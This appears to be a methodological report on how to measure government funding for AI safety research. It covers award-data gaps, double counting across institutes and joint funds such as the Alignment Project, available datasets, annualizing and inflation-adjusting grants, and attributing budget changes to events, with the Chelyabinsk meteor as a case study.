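An agency creates an award record when it gives money to an outside person or organization. If NIST pays its own scientist to study how models fail, the salary comes from NIST's budget and there is no grant or contract to count. Contractors run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, so those laboratories do appear in contract data. But one operating contract can cover thousands of people working on many subjects, and its description won't show how much of the money goes to AI safety.

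The same gap affects the government bodies best known for AI safety work. If CAISI spent all of its $10 million on its own staff, a count of awards would include none of it. The count would also leave out most of what AISI pays its researchers. An analyst therefore has to add the institutes' budgets to the award total, after removing any grants the institutes made.

Classified awards don't appear in public databases. Correcting for misclassification can't fill any of these gaps, because the formula only estimates how many of the collected awards concern safety.

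Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put US government AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion for 2013 to 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. The contracts include purchases that aren't research. Agencies told NITRD that they spent $3.9 billion on AI research in 2024. Growth in spending since 2013 explains some of the difference, and work inside government laboratories probably explains some of it too.

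Award data also exclude unsuccessful applications. Ruan and colleagues have access to about 350,000 applications to UKRI, including the unsuccessful ones, but the public can read only the abstracts of funded projects. If safety awards double after an incident, the funder may have changed its priorities, or twice as many safety researchers may have applied while its priorities stayed the same.

As with work that moves into classified programmes, the gaps can distort comparisons over time even if the classifier makes no mistakes. For example, if a government responds to an incident by hiring 50 researchers at its own institute, the award data won't show the increase.

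## Removing double counting between funders and institutes

Institutes make grants and share programmes with other funders, so adding their budgets to a total of awards can count the same money more than once.

### How the same money gets counted twice

The simplest mistake is to add a budget to one of its own parts. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) gives £60 million for Britain's National Cyber Shield, of which £25 million is for one component. Adding the two figures would wrongly give £85 million. Similarly, a table with one row for DSIT's spending and another for AISI's £66 million counts AISI twice, because AISI's money is part of DSIT's.

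Partners in a joint programme tend to announce the fund's total rather than their own share. In July 2025, AISI opened the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at over £15 million. A few days later, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025), from the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, gave the same total, though the Canadian contribution was at most C$1 million.

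Governments also announce the same money more than once. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the money available through the fund at over £27 million. Only £12 million of that was new, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The other £15 million had already been announced, so adding the two announcements together counts it twice and gives £42 million.

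A project can also appear under two subject headings. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes a C$165,000 grant for estimating very rare failures of language models, such as jailbreaks, in which a user gets round a model's safeguards. The grant could go under evaluation or security, and listing it under both would count its value twice. NITRD avoids this by leaving everything in its AI component area out of its second AI table.

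### Counting at the origin or at the end

Counting money either where it originates or where it is finally spent, but not both, prevents most double counting. The origin is the public body whose own budget supplied the money, and the final spender is the organisation that uses it to do research.

Suppose a government gives its AI safety institute 60 million. The institute spends 50 million on its own research and passes 10 million to a joint fund. A research council adds 5 million from a separate budget, a foreign government's institute adds 3 million, and companies add 4 million. The fund awards all 22 million to universities. The announced public totals would add up to 90 million (60 + 5 + 3 + 22), but the public money is only 68 million.

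An accounting matrix makes this easy to check. It records each payment once, with payers down the side and recipients across the top.

| Millions | To the institute | To the joint fund | Spent on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 60 | | |
| Research council | | 5 | |
| Foreign institute | | 3 | |
| Companies | | 4 | |
| Institute | | 10 | 50 |
| Joint fund | | | 22 |
| **Total** | **60** | **22** | **72** |

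Counting at the origin means adding the public money that enters from outside, which gives 60 + 5 + 3 = 68 million. Counting at the end means subtracting the companies' 4 million from the 72 million spent on research, which also gives 68 million. The announced total is 22 million too high because it includes all the fund's awards. Of that 22 million, 18 million was already in the other three figures and 4 million was private.

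The two methods agree only if the fund pays out everything it receives in the same period. If it awarded 15 million and kept 7 million for the following year, the count at the end would be lower until the fund spent the rest.

Counting at the origin is better for judging whether an event changed a government's budget, because it assigns the money to the body that decided to spend it. It also credits the country that provided the money. In the example, 65 million came from the home government and 3 million from abroad, wherever the universities were. This matters for the Alignment Project, whose first 60 awards went to researchers in eight countries. Counting at the end better shows where research takes place.

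### The Alignment Project

The February 2026 announcements list AISI and more than a dozen partners, most of them without an amount.

| Contributor | Kind of money | Disclosed contribution |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | British public | none |
| UKRI and ARIA | British public | none |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR | Canadian public | up to C$1m |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Australian public | none |
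| OpenAI | Private | £5.6m |
| Amazon Web Services | Private, computing credits | up to £5m |
| Microsoft, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and others | Private | none |

The credits from Amazon Web Services are private and don't belong in a count of public money, whether or not they are part of the £15 million total. They were probably additional. The UK government listed them among the fund's kinds of support without separating them from the £15 million, but Davidson describes them as additional, and the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) gives £15 million as the amount of money to be distributed to research proposals.

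It is also unclear how much of the money passed through the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI told applicants that the funding agreement would be between the "funder(s)" and the organisation hosting the project, and gave separate advice on the length of projects "funded directly by AISI". Some partners probably pay researchers directly, so subtracting the whole £27 million from AISI's budget to avoid double counting would remove too much.

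OpenAI's contribution is the best documented. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the grant at $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, and explains that it would fund more projects in the existing round, not create a new programme. Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer the grant and is also listed as a partner. If it reported the money it handles as its own contribution, a dataset of funders could count the same £5.6 million twice.

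The same small Canadian grants appear in several places and could be counted more than once. CIFAR is funding four projects at C$165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year. That is a firm commitment of C$660,000, which would rise to C$1.32 million if all four were extended. The C$1 million in the headline matches neither figure. Brooks counts the four among 16 projects in the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme, and they are also part of the Alignment Project. Amii, an Alberta research institute, announced two of them again as grants to its own researchers (Amii (2026)). The money presumably comes from the C$50 million that Canada gave its institute, in which case it adds nothing to the Canadian total.

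The Canadian institute also abbreviates its name to CAISI. An automated search for "CAISI" could therefore credit these grants to the American centre.

A partner in the fund may not have given it cash. When the fund opened, the head of UKRI's engineering and physical sciences council spoke of coordinating its efforts with AISI's, and ARIA's representative said the fund would complement ARIA's existing programme on safeguards for AI. Both bodies may have paid into the fund, but they could have said the same if they had only coordinated their own grants with it. On its website, Australia's AI Safety Institute describes joint testing exercises and its sponsorship of a safety forum, but doesn't mention a payment to the Alignment Project. An analyst should record all three contributions as unknown, because entering zero would be a guess.

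The meaning of the fund's total has also changed. The press release put the original fund at "over £15 million", but a ministerial answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* put it at "up to £15m". A later answer, also republished by Parallel Parliament, put the enlarged fund at "up to £27m". The fund's own website, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, has since reported that the first round awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects. That is an average of about £450,000, which is plausible for grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. But in February the government was still planning a second round for the summer, and AISI now thinks a similar programme unlikely in 2026. A list of the awards with their amounts would show whether the first round used all the money.

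### Grants with two funders' names on them

AISI also ran its Systemic Safety grants with UKRI, to fund research on how society can withstand the risks of AI. The government announced up to £8.5 million for them in May 2024 and opened a first phase of £4 million that October. The £4 million was part of the £8.5 million, so adding the two to get £12.5 million would count the first phase twice.

UKRI's involvement doesn't show who paid for the grants. If AISI paid and UKRI administered them, the money belongs under AISI, but if both paid, each share belongs under its own funder. An analyst who adds AISI's whole budget to all the safety awards in UKRI's grant database would double count any grant that AISI financed and UKRI recorded. Matching the two funders' lists by project title and lead researcher would find the overlap.

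In 2023, the US NSF launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme for research on machine-learning systems with strong safety guarantees. NSF planned about $20 million of awards, partly funded by Open Philanthropy, a private grant-maker. NSF can accept donations and spend them through its ordinary grants, so an award record may show a grant's full value without showing that a donor paid for part of it.

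A count of NSF awards would therefore treat the donated money as federal spending. For example, the public share of the $20 million would be $15 million if donors supplied a quarter of it and $10 million if they supplied half. The actual donated amount has to come from the agreement between NSF and the donor. A count based on appropriations would avoid this error because NSF's appropriation doesn't include the gift. Anyone measuring public and private funding together could count the gift twice, once in the donor's list of grants and again in NSF's awards. Compilers of philanthropic data subtract such transfers between funders.

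### CAISI's $10 million and NIST's $55 million

The fiscal 2026 text does not specify whether CAISI's $10 million is part of NIST's $55 million for AI research. If it is, NIST has $45 million for its other AI work. If it is separate, the two amounts total $65 million.

The wording that Federal Budget IQ quotes somewhat supports treating the $10 million as additional. The $55 million is for NIST's "ongoing" AI work, while the $10 million is to "expand on" that work through CAISI. But CAISI's work was also ongoing, and the $55 million roughly matches the total that NIST reported for AI research for 2025, which probably included CAISI's.

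Advocates for more funding also treat the smaller sum as part of the larger one. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations asked House appropriators to increase NIST's budget. Their letter described $55 million for NIST's AI research "with $10 million allocated to" CAISI. The letter isn't official evidence of what Congress meant, and it cites a news article for the figures. The only obvious reason the organisations might have had to understate the current budget was to strengthen their case for an increase.

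CAISI's $10 million is therefore more likely to be part of NIST's $55 million than an addition to it. A dataset should record $55 million for NIST, list CAISI's $10 million as a component, and note $65 million as the alternative total. Either way, the guaranteed minimum is $55 million, because CAISI's figure is a maximum. NIST's spending plan should show which total is right if it lists CAISI separately from the agency's other AI work.

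### Building the matrix when transfers are undisclosed

The matrix should record each payment's payer, recipient, amount, currency, budget stage and period, and whether it is cash or computing credits. Each project needs one identifying number and, normally, one main subject. If a project has two main subjects, the analyst can split its value between them, provided the parts add up to the whole.

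The best evidence for a payment is a pair of documents, one from the payer and one from the recipient, that agree. If the amounts differ, the analyst should check whether the documents use different currencies or budget stages before assuming that one is wrong. The money received by any body that passes funds on must equal what it pays out, plus what it spends itself and any increase in the money it holds. If only one contribution to a fund is unknown, the analyst can find it by subtracting the others from the fund's total.

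The Alignment Project has too many gaps for that, but the published figures still limit the answer. Let *B* be the institute's budget, *F* the joint fund's awards, *C* the contributions to exclude, such as company money, and *T* the institute's own payment into the fund. Then:

public money = *B* + *F* − *C* − *T*

In the invented example, this is 60 + 22 − 4 − 10 = 68.

For AISI, *B* is £126 million for 2025/26 and 2026/27 combined, under the 2025 plan. The calculation covers two years because the fund announced its awards in February 2026 and pays researchers monthly in arrears, so most of the spending falls after the first year. *F* is £27 million. If the total is to count only British public money, *C* has to include at least OpenAI's £5.6 million and the Canadian grants, worth roughly £0.4 million. The result is £147 million minus *T*.

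AISI has not disclosed *T*, which could be up to £21 million. British public money for AISI and the fund therefore came to between £126 million and £147 million. Adding AISI's whole budget to the whole fund gives £153 million. The true figure is below the top of the range, because AISI funded some projects directly and several private partners probably gave money too. The calculation also assumes that AISI paid its share from its own budget. If DSIT gave it a separate sum for the fund, that sum would have to be added.

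An analyst should publish the whole range, because there is no particular reason to think the midpoint is correct. The analyst should also report changes over time as ranges. If spending was between 60 and 70 million in one year and between 66 and 80 million in the next, it could have fallen by 4 million or risen by 20 million. Comparing only the lower figures would show a rise of 6 million and hide the possibility that spending fell.

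The February 2026 announcement came at the AI Impact Summit in India, so an analyst might ask whether the summit led Britain to spend more. The fund grew by £12 million, of which OpenAI supplied £5.6 million. Microsoft, the Australian institute and the other new partners may have supplied some or all of the rest, so British public money in the fund rose by at most £6.4 million and may not have risen at all.

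## Existing datasets, and how to build an annual series from them

No published dataset gives a consistent annual series of government spending on AI safety research. Datasets specific to safety cover mostly private money, and those that track government spending cover all AI research. An analyst has to build the series from parts of several datasets.

### Datasets that single out safety

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put total spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. It covers organisations that explicitly work to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, and leaves out computer scientists who study verification or transparency for other reasons. It doesn't separate public from private money, so it can't show what governments spent.

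The series is meant to count money in the year the work happens. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, awarded a round of safety grants in 2015. Because universities take months to process a grant, the Centre for Effective Altruism assumed that researchers spent none of that money in 2015, 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. Counting the grants in the year they were awarded would have moved much of the growth from 2016 to 2015.

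The series' figures for companies are much rougher. They assume that each industry researcher costs $300,000 a year, including computing. According to the series, a researcher who moves from a lightly funded non-profit to OpenAI becomes roughly ten times as expensive, even if the research stays the same. Several researchers made such moves in 2016, so part of that year's doubling reflects higher pay.

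A later compilation of grants from the major private funds covers 2014 to 2024 and was last updated in January 2025. Open Philanthropy supplies about half the money of the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grant-maker. To avoid counting this money twice, the compiler excludes it from Open Philanthropy's total and counts it when the Long-Term Future Fund awards it.

The compilation contains very little government money. Its total for 2024 is $111.2 million, and the only government programme it includes is NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, at $10 million. According to the compiler, Open Philanthropy paid for a quarter of that programme, which would leave about $7.5 million of public money, or 7 per cent of the total. The compilation omits AISI, whose £66 million budget for 2025/26 was worth about $88 million at the October 2026 exchange rate, or four-fifths of the compilation's 2024 total.

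Government-funded university research is the other large gap. The compiler guessed that academia contributed about $1 million a year beyond what the private funds paid for, but gave a range of $220,000 to $64 million.

Both the compilation and any better successor depend on funders' own grant databases, which are good sources for individual awards but produce uneven annual totals. Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000 and its average was $1.67 million, so a few large grants can determine whether a year's total looks high. A database may also list grants that recipients never received. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to a cryptocurrency exchange, promised roughly $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. The exchange went bankrupt that November, and some recipients probably never got their money. The fund's website and database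 later went offline, which is a good reason to save a dated copy of any database.

### Datasets that count government money

NITRD publishes budget figures for federal computing research from fiscal 1992 to 2025. The figures for 2000 to 2009 and for 2024 are estimates, those for 2010 to 2023 are actual amounts, and the 2025 figure is a request. NITRD intends its subject categories to help people compare years, but it changes them as research and government priorities change. In 2020 it added the AI category and narrowed its category for human–computer interaction to remove the overlap. A series based on the AI column alone would therefore show no spending before 2020, although agencies were already funding AI research under other headings.

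The first AI total was a request of $973.5 million for fiscal 2020, according to Federal Budget IQ (2019). The fiscal 2025 request in NITRD's table was 3.4 times as much, at $3,316.1 million, but it includes $676.1 million for the Defense Department and DARPA, which the first total left out. Without them, the 2025 request is $2,640.0 million, or 2.7 times the 2020 request. Even that comparison is doubtful, because the early figures came from a new reporting process and a newly defined scope for AI, according to NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard*.

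Stanford HAI's AI Index is another possible source of annual figures. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) has a section on public investment in AI, with a separate look at US grants, but no heading for safety research.

The newest tracker is from Brookings, which published its third count of US federal AI contracts in May 2026. Brookings searches contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and reports the results in batches that cover periods of very different lengths. The last column below converts each batch's total to an annual rate, assuming the total covers only that batch's contracts.

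| Contracts effective | Approximate months | Funds obligated | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2022 | 63 | $261m | $50m |
| January 2022 to September 2023 | 20 | $675m | $405m |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | 30 | $7.2bn | $2.9bn |

At annual rates, spending in the Brookings data rose about eightfold between the first two batches of contracts and about sevenfold between the last two, so growth did not accelerate. The increases Brookings reports, over 150 per cent and then 966 per cent, suggest a sharp acceleration only because they are not annualized. The totals also need checking, because one passage puts the middle batch at 489 contracts, while another lists 657 for the Defense Department alone in the same edition.

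NCSES, the statistics office inside NSF, publishes a long series of tables on federal research budgets, going back to fiscal 1978 for basic research. The tables divide the money by purposes such as health or the administration of justice, which are far too broad to isolate AI safety.

| Dataset | Years | Funders | What it counts | Status | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Effective Altruism | 2014–2016, with a forecast for 2017 | Non-profits, universities, companies | Work on existential risk from AI | Published in 2017 | Public money not separated |
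| Compilation of the major private funds | 2014–2024 | Private funds and one NSF programme | Grants for reducing risks from advanced AI | Updated January 2025 | Almost no government money |
| Funders' own grant databases | Varies | One funder or government each | Individual awards | Varies by funder | Award dates differ from spending dates |
| NITRD | Fiscal 1992–2025, AI from 2020 | US agencies | All AI research | Later figures in the May 2026 supplement | No line for safety |
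| Stanford HAI | 2013–2024 | Includes the US government | All AI contracts and grants | Annual report | Includes purchases, no line for safety |
| Brookings | October 2016 to March 2026 | US agencies | Contracts that mention AI | Third edition, May 2026 | Unequal batches, no line for safety |
| Think-tank comparisons of institutes | Mostly 2024 | National governments | Announced institute budgets | Single snapshots | Different periods and stages |
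| NCSES | Basic research from fiscal 1978 | US agencies | All research | Runs to fiscal 2026 | No line for AI safety |

The most promising sources are the institutes' budgets and government award databases, once the analyst has classified the awards. The private compilations are more useful for their methods than for their totals.

### One stage of money, and two ways to date it

An annual series should use the same budget stage in every year. In the third Brookings batch, agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under contracts that could be worth $91.8 billion. A series that switched from obligations to potential contract value would rise almost thirteenfold even if agencies signed no new contracts.

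The stage to use depends on the question. To measure spending, an analyst can use each institute's outturn and spread the value of each outside award over the life of the project, since both approximate the money that paid for research in a given year. To date a decision, the analyst needs the full value of each allocation or award, recorded on the day the government committed to it.

The two methods give very different results for long grants. In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI a five-year grant of $11 million. Suppose a government made the same grant while spending a steady $10 million a year on other safety research.

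| $ million | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grant booked in 2021 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Grant spread over five years | 10 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 10 |

If the analyst books the whole grant in 2021, spending appears to rise by 110 per cent and then fall by 52 per cent, although the research itself did not change that way. Spreading the grant over its term adds $2.2 million a year, so spending rises by 22 per cent in 2021 and stays at that level until the grant ends. Unless the government renews the grant, spending really does fall in 2026.

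For grants that begin partway through a year, the analyst can divide the money by month:

amount in a year = award × months of the project in that year / total months of the project

If the $11 million grant began on 1 October 2021, spreading it evenly over five years gives $0.55 million in 2021, $2.2 million in each of the next four years and $1.65 million in 2026. The even spread is an assumption, so payment records are better where a funder publishes them. If a funder cancels a grant, the analyst should remove the unpaid remainder from the later years.

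Spreading can also create false growth at the start of a series. Imagine a government that has made one $11 million five-year grant every year for a decade, so that five are always running and it spends $11 million a year. If the award database begins in 2015, the analyst sees only the 2015 grant in that year and records $2.2 million. The series then rises by $2.2 million a year to $11 million in 2019, a fivefold increase, even though actual spending was constant. The analyst can avoid this by collecting awards from at least the four years before the series begins, or by discarding the first four years.

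Spreading a grant across years is the wrong choice for dating a decision. It would show the 2021 grant as a modest rise of $2.2 million, which might not appear until 2022 if university paperwork caused a lag. Someone looking for the effect of an event in late 2021 could then attribute the grant to that event, even though the government had approved it months earlier. A list of commitments with exact dates avoids this problem.

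The list should also record how long each commitment lasts. If a government replaces a three-year grant of $6 million with a five-year grant of $10 million, the commitment grows by 67 per cent while annual funding stays at $2 million. The change may still matter, since it gives researchers two more years of secure funding.

### Keeping definitions and prices constant

Programmes change names and categories more often than they change purpose. The simplest way to track them is a table that gives each programme a permanent number and lists every name it has had, with dates. NITRD's list of changes shows how much work this can take. For example, NITRD moved robotics from two older categories into a newer one in 2017, then renamed that category in 2019.

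If an agency changes what it counts and the analyst can't reclassify the old figures, the two series can still be joined if they overlap. For example, if spending in the same year was $40 million under the old definition and $50 million under the new one, the analyst can multiply all the earlier figures by 1.25. This assumes that the ratio was the same in those years, which becomes less plausible further back. Both figures also need to come from the same budget stage. Otherwise the ratio would include changes made to the budget between stages, and the analyst would apply them to years in which they never happened.

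Inflation needs a correction too:

spending in base-year prices = cash spending × price index in the base year / price index in the spending year

CAISI received $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, if we count its 2026 ceiling as the amount it received. If prices rose by 3 per cent a year, the 2026 money would buy what $9.43 million bought in 2024, a real cut of almost 6 per cent. To compare countries, the analyst should adjust each budget with that country's own price index before converting currencies.

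For long grants, the order of spreading and inflation adjustment matters. An analyst who adjusts the $11 million grant as a single sum in its first year will value it at $11 million. Spreading it across its years and then adjusting each year's $2.2 million gives about $10.4 million in first-year prices, because inflation reduces what the later payments can buy.

Adjusting a budget with a general price index, such as the GDP deflator, shows how much of the economy's output a government gave up for safety research, but not how much research the money bought. If competition from AI companies doubles researchers' salaries, a budget that keeps pace with general inflation will pay for far fewer researchers. An index built from an institute's own pay and computing costs would better measure how much research a budget can buy, but few institutes publish enough detail to make one.

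### First-published and revised figures

Agencies revise their figures, sometimes by more than any event could plausibly have changed the budget. The table below gives NITRD's totals for all federal AI research, including supplemental funds where agencies reported them.

| Fiscal year, $ million | November 2024 edition | May 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3,206.6 (actual) | |
| 2024 | 3,013.2 (enacted) | 3,911.3 (actual) |
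| 2025 | 3,316.1 (requested) | 4,191.3 (estimated) |
| 2026 | | 2,822.8 (proposed) |

The later edition, from the National Science and Technology Council, raised the figure for 2024 by 30 per cent without explaining why. This turned the 6 per cent fall from 2023 to 2024 shown in NITRD (2024) into a 22 per cent rise. The direction of change also reversed in the AI component area alone.

A dataset should keep both the first-published and the revised columns. The revised figure is usually the better measure of what the government spent, but the first-published figure shows what legislators and officials could have known when they made the next decision. Anyone who argued in early 2025 that federal AI research was shrinking had official figures to support the claim, even though later figures contradict it.

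Building an annual series includes saving old editions of the sources. An older copy of NITRD's AI dashboard drew on the fiscal 2024 supplement, while a later one draws on the fiscal 2025 supplement. If an agency overwrites its web page each year, an analyst who hasn't kept a copy may be unable to tell a revision from a change in policy.

### Ranges for levels and for changes

Every annual figure needs a range, because much of the uncertainty comes from the analyst's choices and from missing documents. Suppose that an institute spent 60 million and that awards classified as safety research add 20 million, with a plausible range of 15 to 28 million. Up to 6 million of the awards may already be in the institute's budget. The lowest total is 60 + 15 − 6 = 69 million and the highest is 60 + 28 = 88 million. These are outer limits. The true total is more likely to be near the middle if the errors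 are unrelated, but an analyst who applies one definition or one classifier to every award can't assume that they are.

The range for a change in spending can be much narrower than the ranges for the two years suggest. For example, a classifier might catch somewhere between 70 and 90 per cent of safety spending. If the analyst finds, after checking, $16 million of safety awards in one year and $20 million in the next, the true totals are between $17.8 million and $22.9 million in the first year and between $22.2 million and $28.6 million in the second. If the classifier caught the same share in both years, spending rose by exactly 25 per cent, whatever that share was, even though the overlapping ranges alone would allow for no rise at all.

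If the data captured 90 per cent of spending in the first year and 70 per cent in the second, actual spending might have risen by 61 per cent. If those shares were reversed, it would have fallen by about 3 per cent. The analyst should therefore publish a separate range for each year's change and state which errors are assumed to be constant.

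## What it means for an event to cause a budget change

The effect of an event on a budget is the budget the government set after the event, minus the budget it would have set for the same year if the event had not happened. Nobody can observe the second quantity, called the counterfactual, so any claim about cause depends on an estimate of it. Last year's budget is often a poor estimate.

Suppose a ministry spends 20 million on AI safety research, an accident happens, and the next budget is 30 million. If ministers had already planned to spend 28 million, the accident added 2 million, not 10 million. An event can also increase spending relative to what was planned when the budget falls. If the finance ministry meant to cut the 20 million to 12 million and the accident persuaded it to stop at 18 million, the accident added 6 million.

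### Amount, date, purpose and label

An event can change how much money a government provides, when the government provides it, what the money is for, or only what officials call it. In the table, the event happens at the end of year 1, and the government had already planned to increase funding in year 3.

| Millions | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No event | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
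| Event changes the amount | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Event changes the date | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Event changes the purpose or label | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |

In year 2, a larger commitment looks the same as an earlier one. An analyst has to wait until year 3 to tell them apart, and must also know about the planned rise. Bringing money forward still pays for 10 million of extra research in year 2, which could matter a great deal if the danger is close, but it doesn't raise the annual budget in later years above what was already planned.

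A change of purpose doesn't affect the total. The ministry might move 5 million from robustness to dangerous-capability testing, and only someone who had classified the individual awards would notice. If only the label changes, the amount and purpose of the funding stay the same, but a keyword search returns different results.

### The earliest document an event could alter

An event can't change a document that officials finished before it happened. Applying this rule requires a calendar, such as the one below for the US budget for fiscal 2027. Its dates come from *Section 25—Summary of Requirements* (2025) by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the president's request. The last column marks the earliest regular document that an event in March, July or November could change.

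| Date | Document | Earliest for an event in |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | OMB's planning guidance to agencies | March 2025 |
| 8 September 2025 | Agencies' requests to OMB | July 2025 |
| About the end of November 2025 | "Passback", OMB's decisions on those requests | November 2025 |
| 6 January 2026 | Agencies' last entries in the budget database | |
| 2 February 2026 | President's request due | |
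| Spring and summer 2026 | House and Senate committee bills | March 2026 |
| Late 2026 or after | Final agreement | July or November 2026 |

Planning guidance mostly covers deadlines, overall totals and the president's priorities, so a March event would probably first show up as a specific sum in September. After passback, agencies can appeal, but OMB tells them appeals usually change very little. An event in July 2026 could also have influenced a committee that had not yet voted on its bill.

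If a sum appears in a document that predates the event, the event did not cause officials to propose it, though it may have helped the proposal through Congress. If the sum first appears afterwards, the event may have prompted the proposal, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. After a major event, the president can also amend his request or ask for supplemental money without waiting for the next annual budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of the Office of Management and Budget in Budget Development* (2025). These requests are dated, so an analyst can check for them.

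### The Chelyabinsk meteor

On 15 February 2013, a meteor about 18 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. The meteor looks like the obvious reason the White House asked Congress, eight weeks later, to double NASA's budget for finding near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets that pass close to Earth.

NASA's Inspector General, who audits the agency, gave the programme's budget history in *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (NASA OIG, 2014). *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019), an article by the policy chief of the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, gives a second series.

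| Fiscal year, $ million | Inspector General | Dreier, requested | Dreier, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 4 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 2010 | | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| 2011 | 20 | 20.8 | 7.8 |
| 2012 | 20 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| 2013 | 20 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| 2014 | 40 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

By the Inspector General's figures, the budget rose by $36 million between 2009 and 2014, and $16 million of that (44 per cent) came before the meteor. These figures differ from Dreier's table for 2011, when the Inspector General's figure is closer to the request than to the actual amount in the table. But in both sources the budget is about $20 million by 2012.

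The meteor could have caused the remaining increase, the $20 million added in fiscal 2014, because officials could probably still change the budget request when it exploded. Dreier thinks this is unlikely, on the grounds that the White House had already finalised its request. He would be right in a normal year, when passback comes in November, but the administration was running about five weeks late. Roll Call's *Ryan Pokes at Obama Over Anticipated Budget Delay* (2013) reported that passback had still not happened on 9 January 2013. ASDWA's *Federal Budget Release Likely to Be Late* (2013), written for state drinking-water officials, reported that it began only in the last week of January and that agencies needed several more weeks to adjust their plans. The meteor exploded a little over two weeks after passback began.

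The contents of the request support Dreier's conclusion better than its timing does. The $20 million was part of a $105 million plan to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon and send astronauts to it. The Space Review's *To catch a planetoid* lists $40 million for capturing the asteroid, $38 million for the engines to move it and $7 million for studying deflection. NASA needed better searches because it knew of only 13 asteroids of roughly the right size in suitable orbits.

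The plan was also older than the Chelyabinsk meteor. President Obama told NASA in 2010 to send astronauts to an asteroid, and a 2012 study at the California Institute of Technology proposed bringing the asteroid to the astronauts (Wall, 2015, *The Evolution of NASA's Ambitious Asteroid-Capture Mission*). Lori Garver, then NASA's deputy administrator, told Powell in *Exit Interview* that she first heard of the idea about a year and a half earlier, which would be roughly a year before the meteor. She called human exploration the mission's primary aspect.

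The meteor may have affected how NASA presented the money. The slides NASA (2013) released with the request put protecting the planet first among the budget's aims, ahead of human space flight. NASA could easily have reordered the aims in the eight weeks after the explosion, but there is no earlier version to compare the slides with.

Congress had the whole of 2013 to react to the Chelyabinsk meteor. By Dreier's figures, the programme had received only $7.8 million of the $20.8 million requested for fiscal 2011, so full funding was not automatic. In 2014 it received its full request, even though the House science committee had voted to block the asteroid-capture mission. The meteor may have protected the search money. Its effect on the 2014 amount was therefore between nothing and $20 million, probably near the bottom of that range, since Congress had also met the 2012 and 2013 requests in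 full.

The Chelyabinsk meteor may have had a later effect on the budget line's label. SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* credits it with galvanising interest in the threat. NASA set up a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), and renamed the budget line "Planetary Defense" in fiscal 2018. But a 2014 audit by the Inspector General had already recommended a formal programme, after finding that a single official was in charge of the whole effort, and NASA had agreed. The audit described Chelyabinsk on its first page, so the meteor could have contributed to the new office through the audit.

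NASA gave the University of Hawaii $5 million over five years for ATLAS, a system to warn of asteroids about to hit the Earth. The grant was not a response to the Chelyabinsk meteor, though it looks like one, because NASA committed the money in January 2013, a month before the meteor.

### Expected events, common causes and proposals in waiting

Nobody saw the Chelyabinsk meteor coming, and nothing in Washington could have caused it. AI events are rarely so convenient for an analyst.

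A government can learn of a dangerous AI ability months before the public sees it demonstrated, because AISI tests powerful models before their release. Suppose confidential results led ministers to raise a budget from 20 million to 26 million, and a public demonstration then led them to raise it to 30 million. Comparing the budget before and after the demonstration would show an increase of 4 million. That may be a fair estimate of what the publicity added, but the ability itself accounted for the full 10 million. Ministers could also delay an increase they had already agreed and announce it after the demonstration, which would make the publicity look more important than it was.

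An event and a budget increase can also have the same cause. If a new generation of models becomes much better at hacking, criminals may use one to attack a hospital, while officials who see the same ability in their own tests ask for more money. The money might have come without the attack. Finding that budgets rise after incidents wouldn't show that the incidents caused the increases, because both would follow advances in capability. A comparison with a government that saw the same advances but suffered no incident would help, but it needs the statistical methods described in the next section.

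Campaigners and agencies often have a proposal ready when an event happens. For asteroids, the National Research Council had explained in 2010 what larger search budgets could achieve. When a proposal already exists, the event's effect on the budget is smaller than the sum approved, because the proposal might have passed anyway. If a 20 million proposal had a 60 per cent chance of success before an accident and a 90 per cent chance afterwards, the accident added an expected 6 million. If the government approves exactly the sum that campaigners requested before the accident, the accident is a poor explanation of the amount, though it may well explain the date.

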